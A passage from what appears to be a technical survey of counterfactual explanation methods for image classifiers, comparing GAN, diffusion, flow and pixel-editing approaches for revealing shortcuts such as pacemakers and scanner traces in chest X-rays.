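If viewers miss planted shortcuts because the generator cannot draw them, the auditor needs a better generator, since more pictures from the same one will not show them either. The smallest change is to keep the GAN but add the classifier to its training, so that the generator's loss rises when its images omit a cue the classifier uses.

### Training the GAN with the classifier

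Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, built a system called StylEx, which trains a StyleGAN2 generator, a discriminator and an encoder together. The encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a latent code. The generator takes this code and the classifier's output for the photograph, $C(x)$, and draws the reconstruction $x'$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}.$$

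The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ comes from the discriminator and rewards realistic images. The regularisation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, part of StyleGAN2, makes equal steps in the code change the image by more similar amounts. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises differences between the photograph and its reconstruction in their pixels, their activations in a pre-trained network, and their codes from the encoder.

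The classifier loss matters most for shortcuts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\text{KL}}\left[C(x') \,\Vert\, C(x)\right] = \sum_k C_k(x') \log \frac{C_k(x')}{C_k(x)},$$

where $C_k$ is the probability the classifier assigns to class $k$. The loss is zero when the classifier gives both images the same probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. StylEx therefore penalises the score gap during training.

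Suppose losing a letter from a film lowers the classifier's probability of pneumonia from 0.9 to 0.6. The classifier loss is then $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.1)$, or 0.31. A letter that covers 0.6% of the picture adds at most 0.006 to the average pixel difference. If the two losses have equal weight, the classifier loss penalises the missing letter about 50 times as heavily.

After training, a program changes one number at a time in the layer inputs that StyleGAN calls styles, and finds the number with the largest average effect on the classifier. It sets aside the images for which that change had a large effect, then repeats the search on the rest. Lang and colleagues measured how many of 1,000 images changed class when the program could alter up to ten of these numbers:

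| Classifier | Standard GAN | GAN trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The standard GAN generated only retinas that fell into the "healthy" class, a case of mode dropping. Adding the classifier fixed this but made almost no difference for faces, probably because a standard StyleGAN already generates the large features that those classifiers use. The comparison removes both the classifier loss and the classifier's output as an input to the generator, so it doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

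These gains mostly concern legitimate cues, but the method can also reveal questionable ones. When Lang and colleagues asked people to describe the strongest attribute for perceived age, everyone mentioned glasses. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) applied a similar design to chest X-rays in *CheXplaining in Style*. In one counterfactual, they changed a healthy film into one the classifier labelled as an enlarged heart, and a pacemaker appeared. They concluded that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease.

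Atad and colleagues also sped up the search by testing eight directions that account for much of the variation in the styles, instead of testing 3,040 style numbers separately. The faster search took 5 minutes rather than 12 hours and found counterfactuals for 91% to 95% of images, compared with 94% to 96% for the slower search. But a cue that varies little between films may not lie along any of the eight directions, so the slower search is a better choice for an auditor looking for rare cues.

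### Adding the classifier to a CycleGAN

Mertes and colleagues took a CycleGAN, which converts films from one class to the other and back, and added a loss for conversions that don't change the classifier's answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = \mathbb{E}_x \left\lVert C(G(x)) - \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_y \left\lVert C(F(y)) - \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_2^2.$$

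The vectors are the probabilities of the two classes, so every converted film should get a probability of 1 for its new class. A separate loss penalises changes to films that already belong to the target class.

The new method's counterfactuals changed the classifier's answer for 94.68% of 2,972 test X-rays, compared with 37.75% for a plain CycleGAN. The new method's rate was 99.77% for healthy lungs but only 87.19% for cloudy ones. DeGrave and colleagues' plain CycleGANs did reliably change their classifiers' answers, but in one of their datasets the two groups of X-rays came from entirely different sources, so converting an X-ray from one group to the other changed much more than the disease.

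Adding the classifier ties the changes more closely to its outputs. Mertes and colleagues aimed for a probability of 1 so that non-experts could easily see the changes. This high target may also help reveal shortcuts, because reaching a probability near 1 may require changing several cues, while a search that stops just past 0.5 can succeed by changing one obvious cue.

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) modifies StarGAN, which has one discriminator for realism and another for class, by replacing the class discriminator with the classifier to be explained. It also adds a loss for the distance between the original and the altered image. The researchers used the altered images as reference images for heatmaps, not as explanations in themselves. Without the classifier, the GAN's images failed a test in which the researchers randomised the classifier's weights to see whether the explanation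 changed. An explanation that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't depend on anything the classifier has learned.

The main disadvantage is that the auditor has to train a new generator for every classifier, which *LeapFactual* lists among the drawbacks of this approach.

### Reaching the score without showing the cue

The classifier loss specifies a score but not which visible change should produce it, so a generator may learn to reach that score with a pattern that nobody can see.

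Similarly, CycleGANs are known to hide information in the images they generate. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) examined a CycleGAN that converted aerial photographs into maps and back. The recovered photographs contained details that were not visible in the maps. The first generator had stored these details in the maps as a faint high-frequency signal, which the second generator could decode. Training rewarded accurate recovery but did not require the stored information to be visible.

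The same incentive exists when the decoder is a classifier. Suppose that clouding the lungs changes a fifth of the picture's pixels by 0.3 each, an average of 0.06 across all pixels. A speckle that changes every pixel by 0.01 would incur only a sixth of the penalty under a loss like Shih and colleagues', which penalises distance from the original. The discriminator should in principle reject the speckle, but discriminators give weak feedback on faint patterns.

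In StylEx, such a pattern could make the score gap check fail. The reconstruction might leave out the letter but contain a speckle that restores the classifier's score, so the gap would be zero. The generator also receives the classifier's output as an input, so if most films with a probability of 0.9 have cloudy lungs, it may draw cloudy lungs for a patient whose high score came from the letter. The reconstruction loss discourages this but does not rule it out.

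An auditor who trains the generator with the classifier should therefore also measure the score gap with a second network, trained separately to imitate the classifier. If the gap is small for the classifier but large for the imitator, that suggests the images contain a hidden pattern fitted to the classifier's particular weights. The flip rates above were measured without this test, so they show that the altered images changed the classifier's output as intended, but not that a person could see why.

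### Preserving named objects

Adding the classifier to training does little to preserve an object that the classifier ignores. If a pacemaker disappears from a counterfactual for this reason, a doctor may wrongly conclude that removing it changed the diagnosis. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*.

Their GAN takes an X-ray and a desired score, and produces a version of the film that should get that score. They trained it with the classifier and with a special reconstruction loss:

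$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j \frac{\sum_i S_{j,i}(x)\,|x_i - x'_i|}{\sum_i S_{j,i}(x)} + D_{\text{KL}}\left[O(x) \,\Vert\, O(x')\right].$$

$S_{j,i}$ marks whether pixel $i$ belongs to region $j$, such as the heart or the lungs. Averaging the error within each region stops a large background from outweighing a small organ. $O$ is an object detector that finds boxes likely to contain a pacemaker or other hardware in the original image, then estimates whether the same boxes in the reconstruction still contain it. To train the detector, the researchers marked 300 images by hand for each kind of object.

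To test the loss, Singla and colleagues took films in which the detector had found a device and counted how often it still found one in the counterfactual. It did so for 52% of pacemakers, compared with 40% under an ordinary pixel loss, and for 63% of other hardware, compared with 32%. The detector was only 80% accurate, which may partly explain why nearly half the pacemakers went undetected, but the researchers also acknowledge that small wires may be missing from their images.

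The score counts every lost pacemaker as an error. This is a problem for auditors because, if the classifier uses pacemakers, a counterfactual without one may be the correct explanation. The training loss is less strict. Singla and colleagues apply it only when the generator reproduces the original film, either directly or by converting a counterfactual back, so a counterfactual may omit the pacemaker without an immediate penalty. But the generator must then restore the pacemaker when it converts the counterfactual back, which is easiest if the pacemaker was never removed.

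In the invented pneumonia example, keeping the letter in place makes the search for a "healthy" image fail, which is a useful clue if the program reports it. But if the letter's weight is 0.8 instead of 2, the search can succeed by lowering the opacity to about 0.07, where the score reaches 1. The viewer sees the lungs clear while the letter stays the same, and cannot tell that the letter alone supplies 0.8 of the 1 point needed for a diagnosis. Holding an object fixed can therefore hide a shortcut, particularly one too weak to determine the answer by itself.

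Singla and colleagues also tested pacemakers separately, by removing them from 300 films that the classifier had labelled as showing an enlarged heart and filling each gap from its surroundings. The prediction changed by 0.03 on average, and they concluded that pacemakers did not influence the classifier. This is reasonable evidence against a strong effect, although a small change can matter near the top of the scale, where a fall from 0.99 to 0.96 cuts the odds by about three-quarters. Atad and colleagues' pacemaker example does not contradict the result, because it concerns another classifier trained on different films.

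In seventeen responses, the residents who viewed Singla and colleagues' counterfactuals also described changes in density, brightness or other attributes that are unrelated to heart size and that the loss wasn't designed to preserve. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned to use such an attribute as a shortcut. The generator might equally have changed the brightness by accident. Adjusting the brightness of real films and seeing whether the classifier's output changes would help distinguish these explanations.

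An auditor who uses this remedy should run the search twice, once with the named objects fixed and once with them free to change. If the classifier's prediction is much easier to flip in the second run, the objects probably affect the prediction.

### Fitting each photograph more closely

Retraining a GAN takes time, and an auditor may want to recover more detail from an existing one. The search can adjust a separate code for every layer, as described earlier, which gives StyleGAN 9,216 numbers instead of 512. Alternatively, a program can adjust the generator's own weights, $\theta$, until it reproduces one particular photograph:

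$$\min_\theta \lVert G_\theta(z_0) - x \rVert.$$

*Near Perfect GAN Inversion* takes this second approach. Both methods can reduce what inversion loses, and both can make the later edits less informative.

Adjusting the generator's weights may restore the letter without giving the code any control over it. When there is only one photograph to fit, the easiest solution may be for the generator to draw the same letter for every nearby code. The reconstruction is then accurate and the score gap disappears, but the letter appears in both the "before" and the "after" picture, which for the auditor has the same effect as holding the letter fixed.

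Adjusting the generator on a set of films, some with letters and some without, might work better. The code would then have to account for the difference between them, so a search would have a better chance of adding or removing a letter. This would still not guarantee that one direction in the code controls the letter without changing the anatomy.

Searching more numbers gives the program more ways to change the picture, but it also makes unnatural images and adversarial examples more likely. Cohen and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accurate reconstructions and clear explanations when they experimented with autoencoder bottlenecks.

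The trade-off depends partly on how the model is trained. Rodríguez and colleagues added a loss that encourages each number in a variational autoencoder's code to control a separate feature. Such losses usually make reconstructions worse, but their version lost less detail than the standard one. They also compared images by their activations in a pre-trained network, which improved image quality. Their counterfactuals beat those of an earlier GAN method on FID by 6.3 points for smiles and 19.6 for age. These are broad changes to faces, so the result doesn't show that the model could control a small letter.

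### Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes a rapid shift in the field from GANs and autoencoders to diffusion and flow models. A diffusion model's training loss covers every training image, so training usually penalizes it more than a GAN for leaving out a kind of image (mode dropping). Mode dropping is therefore less of a concern, although the best GANs have similar coverage.

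A diffusion explainer usually begins by adding random noise $\epsilon$ to the photograph:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha}\,\epsilon.$$

The photograph is almost unchanged when $\bar\alpha$ is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when it is close to 0. A network trained to remove noise then cleans the picture in small steps, and at each step the program uses the classifier's gradient to push the picture towards the other answer.

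The added noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, but the content of ordinary images is much weaker at high frequencies. Fine detail therefore disappears first. For a pattern whose strength varies randomly between images with variance $P$, and noise with variance 1, the best linear estimate recovers this share of the pattern:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\bar\alpha P}{\bar\alpha P + 1 - \bar\alpha}.$$

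Here are three patterns with illustrative strengths:

| Pattern | $P$ | Little noise ($\bar\alpha = 0.99$) | More noise ($\bar\alpha = 0.9$) | Heavy noise ($\bar\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shadow | 100 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Edge of a letter | 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Faint grain | 0.01 | 50% | 8% | 1% |

The model replaces what it cannot recover with new detail typical of its training images. The result may look sharp even though the original grain is gone. If the classifier relied on that grain, noising and denoising could change its output before its gradient has any effect. An auditor can measure this by running the procedure without the gradient and checking how much the classifier's score changes.

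A fixed scanner pattern may survive better than the table implies. Suppose the pattern changes each pixel by only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, but in the same way on every film. A program that knows the pattern can combine the evidence from 65,536 pixels and detect it at more than 25 standard deviations. A diffusion model could in principle learn to restore such a pattern if enough of its training films came from that scanner. It could not learn to restore grain this way, because grain differs from film to film.

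Adding less noise preserves more detail but also limits what the model can change. Moving a shoulder or removing a tube requires enough noise to obscure the old shape. The best noise level depends on the cue, so an auditor who doesn't know the cue should try several.

Some programs calculate the noise instead of drawing it at random. Bender and Morik run the denoising process backwards to find a noise image from which the model can reconstruct the photograph. They combine it with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a large pre-trained network produces to describe the image. Edits change the embedding, while the noise image preserves details such as background and texture. A scanner trace stored only in the noise image would appear in the reconstruction, but editing the embedding might never change it.

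This method is far faster than its predecessors. It generated about 64 counterfactuals a second on the synthetic Square dataset, while three of the four older methods needed about 50 seconds for each. Retraining with its counterfactuals removed 76% to 83% of the classifier's error, compared with 89% for the best older method. However, the researchers had trained the embedding network for this dataset to predict all four properties of each image, including background brightness, which was the planted shortcut. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not normally have an embedding trained to predict it.

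The procedure for explaining an existing classifier also begins by imitating the classifier with a linear model that takes the embedding as input. If the embedding is the same for films with and without a scanner trace, the linear model cannot use the trace. The embedding network then limits what the explanation can show, however well the diffusion model generates images.

### Compression in latent diffusion

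Many diffusion models save time by working on a compressed image. An autoencoder compresses the image, diffusion alters the compressed version, and the decoder turns it back into pixels. In the original Stable Diffusion, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, and its compressed version has 16,384. Each position in the compressed grid covers 8 by 8 pixels.

A letter 5 pixels high fits inside one of these squares, so four numbers may have to describe both the letter and its surroundings. The decoder often reproduces the general texture but distorts the letter's shape. This can happen even if the diffusion process changes nothing. To separate compression losses from diffusion losses, the auditor should compress and decompress each photograph without diffusion, then compare the result's score with the score after the full process.

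Recent medical methods still face this limit. *MedDiME* (2026) presents a latent diffusion explainer that works at 512 by 512 pixels. To capture finer structures, it proposes higher resolutions and autoencoders designed for medical images as future work. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, use pre-trained latent models without retraining them for each task, which saves a great deal of work. However, a model trained on few X-rays may render markers and tubes poorly.

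Generators now handle large objects better. *FiRe* (2026) reports a 100% flip rate for removing pacemakers from chest X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, with smaller pixel changes than competing methods. *MedDiME*'s only test on chest X-rays was also pacemaker removal. Both tests specify the pacemaker in advance, so success shows that the models can remove one, but not that a search would reveal it to an auditor who had not thought of it.

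### Flows and exact reconstruction

A *flow* is a generator whose every step can run in reverse. It turns a photograph into a code with as many numbers as the photograph has values, then turns the code back into the same photograph, apart from rounding errors. The score gap after inversion is therefore essentially zero.

A flow can also change any pattern of pixels, at least in principle. Its Jacobian is square and invertible, so no pattern that affects the score is orthogonal to every column. In practice, the search still favours some patterns over others. Take the simplest flow, $x = \mu + Az$, where the numbers in $z$ are independent with variance 1. The images then have covariance $\Sigma = AA^{\top}$, and a small step along the gradient changes the picture by

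$$\Delta x = \eta A A^{\top} \nabla_x f = \eta \Sigma \nabla_x f.$$

The search changes each independent pattern in proportion to its variance in the training images. Adversarial speckle hardly occurs in real films, so the search changes it very little. A letter that appears on only some films has more variance and can change more. As with a GAN, a scanner trace a tenth as strong as another pattern changes only a hundredth as much for the same gradient. The flow can generate the trace, but the search may change the classifier's output by altering something else first.

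Some methods use a flow for only part of the process. *LeapFactual*, from 2025, trains a flow to map between two kinds of latent code. Running it backwards with the original class removes information about that class, and running it forwards with another class adds information about the new one. Both steps are invertible, but the codes come from a separate generative model, and the flow cannot restore anything that model lost when it encoded the photograph. An auditor should check whether the whole process is invertible before relying on a flow's exact reconstruction.

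### Editing the pixels

The most direct alternative is to drop the generator and change the pixels themselves. This method can alter a letter, a tube or a scanner trace without first learning to draw it. With an ordinary classifier, the result is usually an adversarial example, but the changes are more likely to be visible if the classifier was trained to resist such examples.

That training repeatedly looks for the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image and teaches the classifier to answer correctly despite it:

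$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\left(f_\theta(x + \delta), y\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed at any pixel. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and a scanner adds a pattern of strength 0.01. Training can erase the pattern from films that have it and add it to films that don't, so the classifier learns not to rely on it. A search then has to change something larger to flip the classifier's answer.

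Robust training, however, changes the classifier. If the hospital's existing classifier uses the scanner pattern, an explanation of a robust replacement will miss that pattern because the replacement no longer uses it. Pixel edits are therefore most useful when the hospital intends to deploy the robust classifier. Zaher and colleagues' distance measure, which uses features from robust networks, keeps the original classifier but also discourages changes in faint cues.

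Lang and colleagues describe an earlier method that also avoids a generator. It changes the classifier's answer by replacing a few patches of one real image with patches from another. The patches can contain real letters, tubes and grain, which a generator might not reproduce accurately. However, the resulting images are often unrealistic, and the seams between patches may affect the classifier's score. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) is more recent work without a generator, and it leaves open whether clinicians will find its images useful for auditing.

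### Should an explanation include cues nobody can see?

Researchers disagree about what to do when the smallest change that flips a classifier is invisible. Bender and colleagues treat such changes mainly as adversarial noise and filter them out. Others regard faint patterns as part of what the classifier has learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* states this position most directly.

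The case for filtering is that almost any ordinary classifier, with or without a shortcut, responds to some kind of invisible speckle, so finding one reveals little about the particular classifier. People cannot describe the speckle or judge whether it makes medical sense. Retraining with the counterfactuals also corrected less of the classifier's error when Bender and colleagues removed the filter.

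Filtering may remove a faint pattern that is real, predictive and present in thousands of photographs. If a classifier detects pneumonia by the noise of the scanner in the emergency department, that noise is the most important thing to know about the classifier, because its performance may collapse when the hospital buys a new scanner. A filtered explanation would show clearer lungs and omit the noise. The experiments on high-frequency detail and on predicting race from X-rays suggest that networks can use information that people cannot identify.

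Much of the disagreement comes from treating "invisible" and "adversarial" as the same thing. A speckle made for one set of weights and a scanner trace are both invisible, but the speckle may never occur in a real film, while the trace occurs in every film from that scanner. Testing the change on an imitator helps tell the two apart. Bender and Morik describe flips that pass this test as real changes in content, but the test does not require the change to be visible, so a scanner trace that both networks had learned would also pass.

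The test can also wrongly reject a cue that the imitator failed to learn. Swapping the pattern between real films is a more direct check, but the auditor needs to isolate the pattern first.

Filtering suits explanations for patients and doctors, who need to understand a change and compare it with what they know about the disease. It also suits correcting visible shortcuts, because someone has to judge whether each altered image still shows the disease. An auditor who wants to predict how the classifier will behave at another hospital should keep the faint cues and measure them, even if no picture can show them clearly. Developers can reasonably use both, as long as they don't present a filtered explanation as a complete account of what the classifier uses.

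| Change to the method | Loss it can repair | Evidence | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the GAN with the classifier | Cues that ordinary GAN training omits | Flips for retinal disease rose from 0% to 100%, and for pneumonia from 37.75% to 94.68% | A hidden pattern can produce the right score, and each classifier needs its own GAN |
| Preserve named objects | Pacemakers and other hardware lost in reconstruction | Pacemaker preservation rose from 0.40 to 0.52 | The explanation may conceal that the classifier uses the object |
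| Search more codes or adjust the generator to one photograph | Details lost in inversion | Closer reconstructions | Edits become less meaningful, or the restored cue cannot change |
| Use diffusion on pixels | Mode dropping and poor image quality | Coverage similar to that of the best GANs | Noising and denoising can replace the original grain |
| Use latent diffusion | The same losses, at lower computing cost | Recent medical methods work at 512 by 512 pixels | Compression can distort small text and thin wires |
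| Use a flow on the whole image | All inversion loss | Exact reconstruction by design | The search may still favour stronger cues |
| Edit pixels of a robust classifier | All generator and inversion loss | No generator limits the changes | Robust training may remove the shortcut that the original classifier used |
| Copy patches from real images | Letters and objects the generator cannot draw | The patches contain real detail | Seams and unrealistic combinations can affect the score |
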